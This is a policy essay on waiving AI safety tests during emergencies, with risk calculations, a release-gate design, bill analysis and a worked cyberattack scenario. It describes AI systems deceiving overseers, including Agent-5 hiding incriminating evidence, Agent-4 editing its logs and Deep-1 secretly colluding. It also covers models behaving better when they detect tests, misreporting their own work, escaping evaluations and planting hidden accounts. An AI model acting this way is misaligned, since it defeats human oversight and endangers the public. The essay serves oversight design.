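The calculation changes if the emergency could kill everyone, as a rogue AI might. H is then about the same on both sides and cancels out. If waiting for the test would raise the chance of catastrophe by r, and the new system would remove a share e of that increase, skipping the test is worth it when e × r > p × q. With the same values for the other terms, r must exceed about 3 percentage points. A fast-spreading rogue AI could plausibly raise the risk that much during the wait, so the case for a waiver can be strong in the worst emergencies.

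However, an AI-caused emergency is also evidence about p. Suppose a misaligned model would have a 20 per cent chance of causing an attack like this one, and the chance of such an attack would otherwise be 2 per cent. If officials had put the probability that the new model was misaligned at 2 per cent, the attack should raise it to

(0.02 × 0.2) ÷ (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.17.

If p is 17 per cent, r must exceed about 28 percentage points. Good evidence that someone else caused the attack would lower p again, so finding the culprit is one of the most useful things officials can do before they decide.

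If the new system caused the emergency, e is also unreliable, because the system can prevent enough harm to win trust. Sable-mini's cures, for example, work at first. Any estimate of h that comes from the system is equally suspect.

The formula also leaves out harm from the test itself. Anthropic has counted four incidents in which misconfigured evaluations let Claude models onto the open internet. If a model is very good at hacking, this risk counts in favor of skipping the test, unless testers can contain the model.

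### Mythos Preview and the selected defenders

The nearest real case is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an "urgent attempt" to use such abilities for defence before they spread to people who would misuse them. The company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

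The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

As in the stories, people turned to a powerful new AI because of a danger from AI. But Anthropic was preparing for an emergency it expected, and it tested the model before announcing the programme. It also had outside groups, including government organisations, test the model for loss of control and other risks. It then allowed less access than usual, limiting partners to defensive cybersecurity work, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this.

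Limiting access protects well against misuse, since fewer people can use the model for an attack, but less well against misalignment. The partners build much of the software the world relies on, so a misaligned model could do unusual damage by adding a subtle flaw to a repair or not reporting a flaw it had found. The main safeguard is that people can check each repair before installing it.

A very short test may catch little, as an earlier step in the same release shows. Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before making the model widely available inside the company on 24 February. Staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's safety report. The review was better than no waiting period, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later. The Institute for Security and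 Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved but not free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

### Using one AI to hunt another

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers how the United States could respond at short notice to a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. One option is to release specialised AI tools with little or no autonomy. Some would compete with the rogue AI for computing resources, and others would find and remove it.

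A tool of the second kind would have to defeat an opponent that adapts while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that keep the tool safe could also make it lose. The tool might have much more computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. An off switch on tools that compete for resources would help people regain control afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative, but thinks they are more likely to work than a global internet shutdown or electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions.

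Such a tool would also be a bad candidate for a waiver. Anthropic could reduce the possible harm from Mythos Preview by limiting where people used it, but a tool that hunts a rogue AI has to enter any system the rogue AI has reached. If the tool turned out to be misaligned, responders would have to remove it as well as the original rogue AI.

Gruetzemacher lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest responses to a hostile system, alongside closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, and before any network shutdown. That order makes sense for limiting disruption to ordinary life, but in a mild incident h is small, while a flaw in the countermeasure could do just as much harm as in a severe one. A government would therefore have little justification for using an untested countermeasure so early. If it wants this option, it should build and test the system before a crisis so that it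 won't need a waiver.

### Safer options

Officials should compare the new system with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. If an older, tested model could prevent 20 per cent of the deaths in the cyberattack example, the new one would save only 140 more people over the 14 days, and the break-even value of H would fall from 42,000 to 14,000. An older model's good record is only moderately reassuring, because Sable-mini had one too. A copy stored offline since before the emergency would be safer, because a rogue AI could not have replaced its weights.

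A narrow system can be safer still. A model that proposes drugs doesn't need internet access, and doctors can test its proposals on a few patients first. But narrowness doesn't restrict who directs the system. In the Sable story, the specialist system that designs the plague is narrow and obedient. A trial lasting a few weeks would also have missed cancers that return much later.

Disconnecting networks avoids relying on a new AI. Vermeer doubts that the United States could shut down the whole internet, because it has too many alternative routes, and notes that a shutdown would contain a rogue AI without removing it. Cutting off one company's network or one data centre is much easier, and Vermeer thinks such local measures are likely to be critical, though the study doesn't assess them. Ordinary security may also be enough. Britain's cyber agency judged that it was for nearly all the AI-assisted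 attacks it saw in autumn 2026.

Officials could also shorten the test. Suppose a three-day version would catch 40 per cent of dangerous flaws instead of 50 per cent. If a flaw would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths from delay and missed flaws are:

- no test: 2,000
- three-day test: 90 + 1,200 = 1,290
- full test: 420 + 1,000 = 1,420

The short test is best here, but if a flaw would kill a million people, the full test is better, with 10,420 expected deaths rather than 12,090. Officials could also give the system a small role after three days and continue testing, as long as they could still withdraw it. In the Sable story, withdrawing Sable-mini would have meant giving up the only source of cures.

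## Relying on the AI under review to judge the urgency of its release

An official deciding whether to waive a safety test must estimate how much harm a threat will do while the test is carried out and how likely the untested system is to be dangerous. In a fast crisis, the system awaiting release may be the most capable source of both estimates. That makes the decision circular, because the estimates deserve trust only if the system is safe, which the test was supposed to establish.

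### Agent-5 makes its own case

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Agent-5 persuades American commanders in 2028 that China is using AI to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It also promises to supply, within a few months, weapons that can resist anything China produces. Despite their discomfort about taking people out of military decisions, the commanders speed up Agent-5's deployment.

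The Chinese AI gives Beijing the same advice, and the two build-ups make both warnings come true. By 2029 each country has many new weapons, so an analyst who checked Agent-5's claim then would find plenty of evidence for it. Officials need to check such a warning before they respond to it, because evidence gathered afterwards may only reflect the other side's reaction.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has been preparing for its release since the previous year. It knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop it and keeps that evidence from appearing, while producing plenty of evidence that encourages trust. It also designed much of the system that monitors it. *AI 2027* argues that none of this requires superhuman persuasion, and that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

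In a shorter summary of the story, the AI Futures Project gives the AI's "stellar performance" on tests as one reason the government deploys it so widely. In that version, the tests helped the system gain its authority, so premise 4 of the argument from emergency, that the skipped test would have exposed the misaligned system, is false.

### Two models test each other

In the AI Futures Project's sequel, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other. The Department of Energy gives isolated copies of each model both models' complete memory banks and logs. Over a week, the copies design and run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to come up with. They decode each other's memories, set each other real tasks and look for signs of deception in each other's internal activity.

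Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, and it is right. But Agent-4 has already removed the conclusive evidence from its logs and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious actions. The human scientists can't tell which model to believe.

In *AI 2027*, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that the evidence against it is inconclusive. The White House shuts it down anyway, because it judges the model "more likely than not to be misaligned". This standard of proof matters more than the quality of the tests, because a system that can edit its own records can keep the evidence inconclusive indefinitely.

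Chinese researchers then ask their own model, Deep-1, to help interpret the published results. Deep-1 is secretly working with Agent-4 and steers them towards doubt. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two.

### Would the test have caught the problem?

Real models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this distinction in six models using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

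Models don't always mention what they have noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by Britain's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anyone who relied on the models' written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The pattern isn't universal, since Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models.

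Awareness matters for premise 4 only if it changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a test environment with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took peralice a couple of days and the comparison covers only one environment, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

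A drop of that size weakens a test without making it useless. If runs are independent, testers need 6 runs at the higher rate of cheating, and 32 at the lower one, for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. More runs would not help against a model that never misbehaved when it suspected a test.

Earlier research is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. They also cite a study of open models in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers.

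In their own experiment on detection, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thought someone was testing it, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried three types of methods for reading the model's internal activity, including ten linear probes. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues.

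But the tests the model recognised were mostly exam questions. It marked 99.7 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 5 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and none on AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks to carry out. More capable models may do better, but they could still miss safety tests that don't look like tests.

Developers now routinely measure models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic called Mythos 5's awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company looks for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity and studies what happens when it suppresses the relevant signals. If a model behaved worse with the signals suppressed, its good behaviour in the ordinary test would be less reassuring.

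Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An official would need that information to judge how much protection a skipped test would have given.

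Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for some tests than for others. In *AI 2027*, the staged temptations reveal nothing about Agent-4, while the added noise and the probes do. A waiver would lose little if it cancelled only the staged temptations, but if it also cancelled the noise and the probes, it would remove the only methods that had detected anything.

### AI models in their own evaluations

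AI already does much of the work of evaluating AI. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, based on what it calls an automated alignment assessment. In the audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined each transcript with tools for reading internal activity, and an AI judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for signs such as awareness of the test.

People still decide what the results mean. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. METR and the AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5.2.

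Events outside the planned tests can also change the assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Some of those incidents affected other organisations, so the evidence didn't depend on the models' own accounts.

Those accounts can be wrong, sometimes because of poor judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced, partly because the agents had misjudged the standard for publishable research. An agent with that weakness could overestimate its own safety without intending to deceive.

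peralice's experience is more worrying. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and after skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. An official with a day to decide might have stopped at the explanation.

### Trust in automated advice

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid caught 97 per cent of certain events, while those with a usually reliable aid caught only 59 per cent of the same events when it failed to flag them. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

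An emergency may make this reliance worse. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm while 26 people took part in what seemed to be an unrelated study. All 26 followed a guide robot instead of leaving by the door they had entered by, even though half had just watched it navigate badly.

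People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), found that people who saw a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it for a human forecaster who did worse. This tendency protects against a visibly unreliable adviser, but a scheming system would try to build a good record first. Agent-5 has such a record by the time it warns about China, and officials who use it for hours every day would find losing it disabling.

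Cabinet members and generals have more at stake than students, and they have staff to challenge the AI's advice. But they may have less time, and their staff may be using the same AI.

### False missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because test data simulating one had got into the live warning system. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

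Officers cancelled the alert because other equipment contradicted the computers. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that US radars could track incoming missiles and US satellites could detect launches almost anywhere on Earth, and neither showed an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that low tension between the two countries encouraged scepticism from the start.

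During one of these false alarms, an assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning and reported 250 Soviet missiles, then later 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980.

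The June alarm came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages reporting "000" missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing unusual. A White House memo reported that the fault recurred three days later and some crews scrambled again.

Sensors can also produce false warnings. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes an October 1979 incident in which a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launch. Independent confirmation works because two separate systems are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time. NORAD also built a separate site for developing and testing software, so that test data could not reach the live system again.

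A simple calculation shows why this matters even more when the source of the warning might be misaligned. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy is preparing an attack and, separately, a 5 per cent chance that their AI is misaligned. An honest system would warn them only if the attack were real, while a misaligned one would always warn them. The chance of a warning is then

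0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145.

The warning raises the chance of an attack to 0.1 ÷ 0.145, or about 69 per cent, but it also raises the chance that the AI is misaligned to 0.05 ÷ 0.145, or about 34 per cent. The next case adds a sensor that the AI can't influence and that is right 95 per cent of the time.

| What officials know | Chance of a real attack | Chance the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
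| Nothing yet | 10% | 5% |
| The AI warns of an attack | 69% | 34% |
| The AI warns and the sensor agrees | 98% | 7% |
| The AI warns and the sensor shows nothing | 10% | 90% |

Officials can use the sensor to learn about the AI as well as the enemy. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that an honest AI never raises a false alarm. If it sometimes did, a silent sensor would be weaker evidence of misalignment. Officials would lose the benefit entirely if the AI could alter the sensor's readings, as Agent-5 probably could once it was running inside the armed forces.

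### Human judgement and the cost of refusing advice

People misjudge threats even without AI. In 1983, Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking a decisive advantage, possibly to launch a nuclear first strike, according to an American intelligence review described in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). They put nuclear forces on alert during a war scare that lasted several months.

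A human source can also have a stake in how officials respond to his claims. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whom German but not American intelligence had interviewed. He later admitted that he had invented the story because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. Because a source may have such a stake, officials would have needed independent confirmation of his claims, just as they would need it for Agent-5's.

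Ignoring a warning just because an AI produced it would be a mistake. In the sequel to *AI 2027*, American leaders are tempted to dismiss Russian and Chinese threats of nuclear war. Elara-3 persuades them to negotiate by pointing out that misaligned AIs are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation the way people do. A government that refused all advice from AI would have missed the best analysis available to it.

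Officials can investigate an AI's warning without treating it as a reason to release the system. If the AI reports a weapons factory at a particular site, analysts can check satellite images. But if it reports that an enemy's AI will become unstoppable within a week, nobody may be able to check in time, and the case for skipping the test then depends entirely on the word of the system that would benefit. Brzezinski also had little time, since a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but the sensors could settle the question that quickly because the United States had built them years before.

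## Designing release gates that hold during an emergency

If a law requires safety tests for frontier models and allows no exceptions, officials will probably break it in a bad enough crisis, and nothing in the law will limit what they do next. But a loosely worded exception lets officials skip the tests whenever waiting is inconvenient. A good exception takes effect within days in a real emergency and is too much trouble to use at other times.

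Poland's constitution has a version of the first fault. The president can declare a state of emergency for up to 90 days, and parliament can extend it once, by up to 60. It then has to end, so a government still in a crisis on day 151 would have to break the constitution or give up powers it might need.

### Ackerman's growing majorities

In 2004 the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed an "emergency constitution" for democracies that suffer occasional terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for one week, or for up to two if the legislature wasn't sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless a simple majority of legislators approved it for two or three months. Extending it by two months would take 60 per cent of the votes, another two months would take 70 per cent, and every later renewal would take 80 per cent.

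In a legislature of 100 members, 41 opponents could end the emergency at the first renewal, and 21 could do so a few months later. Under America's National Emergencies Act, by contrast, opponents need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a president's veto.

Ackerman expected the rising threshold to change behaviour before anyone lost a vote. Moderate legislators could support the emergency at first, when the public was frightened, and oppose it later without looking weak. The executive, knowing it would need its opponents' votes, would use its powers more mildly. It would also be tempted to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to documents. South Africa's constitution already has a simpler rising threshold, in which extensions after the first need the votes of 60 per cent of the National Assembly.

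The main objection is that an official emergency procedure makes emergency declarations more common. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) imagine a terrorist attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people. Few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that the attack wasn't serious enough to count as an emergency. After several false alarms, the public might see each declaration as an empty political exercise. Ackerman admitted that officials might use the new procedure for middling crises, and relied on the later votes to limit the damage.

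In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If politicians exploit panic to gain power, it is hard to see why they would pass a law that stops them. They might still pass it in a calm year, when neither party knows who will be in office during the next crisis.

The scheme is also too slow for AI. A misaligned model could copy itself to other computers within hours, and legislators couldn't undo that by voting. Requiring growing majorities could stop a government from waiving tests for one model after another, but it would do little about the first model. The gate also has to limit what that model can do while the waiver lasts.

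Rules written in advance can supply some of those limits. In *Clarity Before Crisis*, an essay on financial regulation, Menon (2026) wants Congress to define the facts that trigger an emergency power, restrict the tools it makes available and require officials to be open from the moment they act. Ackerman would have called this useful but insufficient. He thought a president's lawyers could stretch almost any wording, so someone outside the executive must be able to refuse.

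### Seven features and how they fail

*The person who declares the emergency should not gain from the release.* In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator but could not choose himself, which gave him a reason to resist unnecessary appointments. An AI law could bar both the developer and the agency that wants the model from declaring an emergency. This targets premises 2 and 3, that someone has the power to waive the gate and that this person uses it. Hastings-Woodhouse applies a similar principle to a government AI project, in which the team that estimates the risk of catastrophe would be separate from the project's managers. The separation fails if the president can dismiss whoever refuses, or if the whole government expects to look decisive by releasing the model.

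*Some tests should never be waivable.* The FDA's emergency authorisations lower the standard of evidence for a medical product but still require a review. A minimum test for an AI model could confirm that the weights are the ones testers have been examining, check that the model can't escape the environment it will run in, and look for signs of deception in its internal activity. If the most revealing tests always take place, premise 4 becomes much weaker, because the tests officials skip would probably not have exposed the problem.

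A minimum test can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. It can also fail if developers gradually adopt the three-day emergency review as their normal standard. A law could prevent the second failure by allowing the short test only during a declared emergency.

*Access should grow in steps that people can reverse.* This targets premise 5, that the waiver lasts long enough for the system to gain access and authority. For a model that repairs computer networks, the steps might look like this.

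| Step | What the model may do | How people could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest repairs while working offline on copies of damaged systems | Reject the suggestion or reinstall the old software |
| 2 | Change one isolated live network while engineers watch | Disconnect the network and restore a backup |
| 3 | Work across many networks with occasional checks | Withdraw its access everywhere and rebuild whatever it changed |

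Each step is harder to undo than the one before, especially as people come to depend on the model. Once hospitals can't run without it, reversing a decision may be politically impossible even if it is technically possible.

*The waiver should expire automatically.* The model's passwords and computing budget should expire with it, so that the model stops unless officials act to keep it running. This also counters premise 5. A government could get around the limit by letting a waiver lapse and declaring a new emergency the next day. Ackerman foresaw this, and under his proposal the threshold for declaring a new emergency would fall only as gradually as it had risen. A waiver for a slightly updated model should likewise count as a renewal, or a company could restart the waiver period with each version.

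*Testing should continue after the release.* If the testers have not finished by a fixed date, or if they find a serious fault, the model should lose its access automatically. That shortens the time a hidden fault can do damage, which again weakens premise 5. The most likely failure is that the crisis response takes the staff and computing power the testers need.

Reports of serious incidents involving deployed models also have to arrive quickly. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), Europe's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both deadlines are long for an untested model deployed on a power grid. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system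 for urgent intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

*Evidence of the threat should come from sources the model can't influence.* If officials name those sources before a crisis, they can't choose convenient ones during it. This requirement makes a mistaken waiver less likely, which weakens premise 3. It fails if the supposedly separate analysts all use the same AI to write their reports, or if the evidence is so secret that only the agency requesting the model can check it.

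*Governments should keep tested systems in reserve.* An official with a fairly good model ready to use has much less reason to gamble on an untested one, so premise 3 becomes less likely. Tribe and Gudridge's criticism of Ackerman supports this approach. They argued that counterterrorism needs narrow powers that are always available more than it needs broad powers for a few months, and network defence is similar. An old reserve model may be useless against attackers with newer tools, so governments would need to test a replacement every few months.

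The minimum test and the reversible steps are probably the most valuable features, because they still protect people after an official makes a bad decision. Keeping the power to declare an emergency away from those who would benefit from it matters less while companies can set aside their own rules at a president's request.

### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any of them would therefore do more than the voluntary framework to create the release gate that premise 1 assumes exists in the United States.

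The FRONTIER Act, which dates from July, would set requirements that vary with the size of the developer (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a summary from Capitol Releases. The bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, so it reaches the internal use that matters most in the takeover scenarios.

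The July text also treats a developer's precautions as acceptable when the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. This rule is reasonable in normal times but could loosen in a crisis. If a cyberattack is killing people, the benefit of releasing a model that might stop it goes up, and a model that failed the comparison on Monday could pass on Tuesday without a waiver or any new safety evidence. A fixed minimum test would prevent this, but the revised version, led by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer.

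Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. This is the clearest release gate of the three, and it would leave a record, since somebody would have to approve the model. But an approval can be a disguised waiver if the regulator can shorten the review. The Commerce Department is part of the executive branch, so a president who wanted the model could pressure the person deciding. To hold in an emergency, an approval law needs a list of tests that the regulator can't drop.

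The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would already know a model when a crisis began, which could make a three-day test much more informative. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. A company would then have a financial reason to refuse an early release, unless the government promised to cover its losses. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, so the draft would offer little protection in a crisis in 2027.

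For all three bills, the wording on emergencies and national security could matter as much as the main requirement. If Congress exempted military and intelligence users altogether, as the EU AI Act does, the armed forces could adopt an untested model without a waiver. A narrower exception could let them use a model early but still require the minimum test and an expiry date.

### Amodei's waiting period

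In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This wait should be easier to keep in an emergency than a ban on all use. Hospitals under attack might need a new model to repair their networks, but they wouldn't need the model to design its successor. Officials could allow the repairs and still forbid the design work, which is the more dangerous use in scenarios such as *AI 2027*. The wait would be much harder to keep if the emergency were a rival's lead in AI, because the whole purpose of the waiver would then be to speed up research.

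Waiting achieves little unless people spend the time testing. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed the model's most worrying behaviour. A 90-day wait would give testers far more time, but the law would need to specify what they must do and what result would extend the wait. It would also need to define "much stronger" carefully, or a company could avoid the wait by reaching the same capability through several small improvements.

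### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI reviews models before staff use them and before release, and it has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Of the measures already in use, this combination is the closest to granting access in steps that can be reversed.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In the September incident, the research agent's job ran for two and a half hours, even though someone began investigating early. A faster switch would have saved little of that time if people were still deciding whether to use it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff as well as leaders order an emergency pause, which could shorten the decision.

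The system also works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could no longer guarantee a halt if it gave a model to the armed forces to run on their own machines. A waiver should therefore require the government to install an equivalent switch before it receives the weights. OpenAI's leadership controls both the reviews and the switch, so neither would protect against the company itself deciding to release a model early.

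### China's plans for AI emergencies

China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

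China's current measures mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security, so Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make each developer announce in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards will follow if a model has them. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already works this way. The developer adds protection and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line", and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

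Choosing the response in advance helps because frightened officials don't have to invent one. But these plans are for emergencies caused by AI. They help officials decide when to restrict a dangerous model, and are less useful when officials want to release an untested model to counter someone else's attack. A red line would help in that case only if it still applied during the emergency.

### A cyberattack halfway through a review

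Suppose a law has all seven features. It requires a 30-day review of each frontier model and a minimum three-day test that nobody can waive. Waivers of other requirements last 14 days. A new model, much better than its predecessors at repairing damaged networks, has reached day 15 of its review.

**Day 15.** Attackers disable computers at 40 hospitals and two electricity companies. The energy secretary asks for immediate access to the new model, and its developer is willing to provide it. The law doesn't let either of them declare an emergency, so the request goes to a standing panel that includes a member chosen by the opposition. Meanwhile, the government starts an older, tested model from a copy it has kept offline. Within hours, that model is helping engineers with the simpler repairs.

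On day 16, the panel checks whether the attack meets the legal trigger, a loss of power or hospital care affecting at least a million people. It relies on electricity meters and telephone calls to hospitals. The panel gives no weight to the new model's prediction that the whole grid will fail within four days, because nobody can confirm it. Investigators trace the attack to a criminal group and find no sign that the new model was involved. The panel declares an emergency and publishes its reasons, and the minimum test begins.

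**Days 16 to 18.** Testers confirm that they have the right weights and give the model 50 repair jobs on simulated networks. They find nothing wrong. But suppose the model secretly adds an account for its own later use in 1 per cent of its repairs. The chance of seeing this at least once in 50 jobs is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39,

so the short test would miss it about 61 per cent of the time.

On day 19, the panel allows the first step in the table. The model works offline on copies of the damaged systems, and engineers check and install its repairs. Its access will end after day 32.

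On day 22, the energy secretary asks to let the model work directly on live networks. The panel refuses because the offline repairs are going well and direct access would be harder to reverse.

**Day 26.** The rest of the review has continued, and testers have now run 300 more jobs, which gives them about a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of repairs. They find two hidden accounts, and the model's access ends the same day. Engineers have already installed 400 of its repairs, about four of which probably contain such an account. They can't be sure which ones, so they use the installation log to reverse all 400 and redo the work with the older model. Some hospitals lose their computers again for a day or two.

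That is a serious harm, and patients may die because of it. But the model never had a connection that would let it use the accounts. If the energy secretary had received the model on day 15 with direct access to every damaged network, it would have had 11 days to use the accounts before anyone found the fault, assuming the tests had continued.

If the tests had found nothing, the model would have passed its ordinary review after day 30 and no longer needed the waiver. If the review had run late, the legislature could have extended the waiver from day 33 by a simple majority. Under Ackerman's thresholds and 14-day renewals, keeping the untested model in use after day 74 would have needed 80 per cent of the votes.

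Whether the tests catch the model misbehaving depends heavily on how often it does so. If it added a hidden account in only one repair in 1,000, the 350 test jobs would have about a 30 per cent chance of revealing it. A model that recognised that the test networks were simulated might add no hidden accounts until it reached a real network. The engineers who check each repair would then be the last defence, and after three weeks of a national emergency they would be tired and under pressure to approve repairs quickly.
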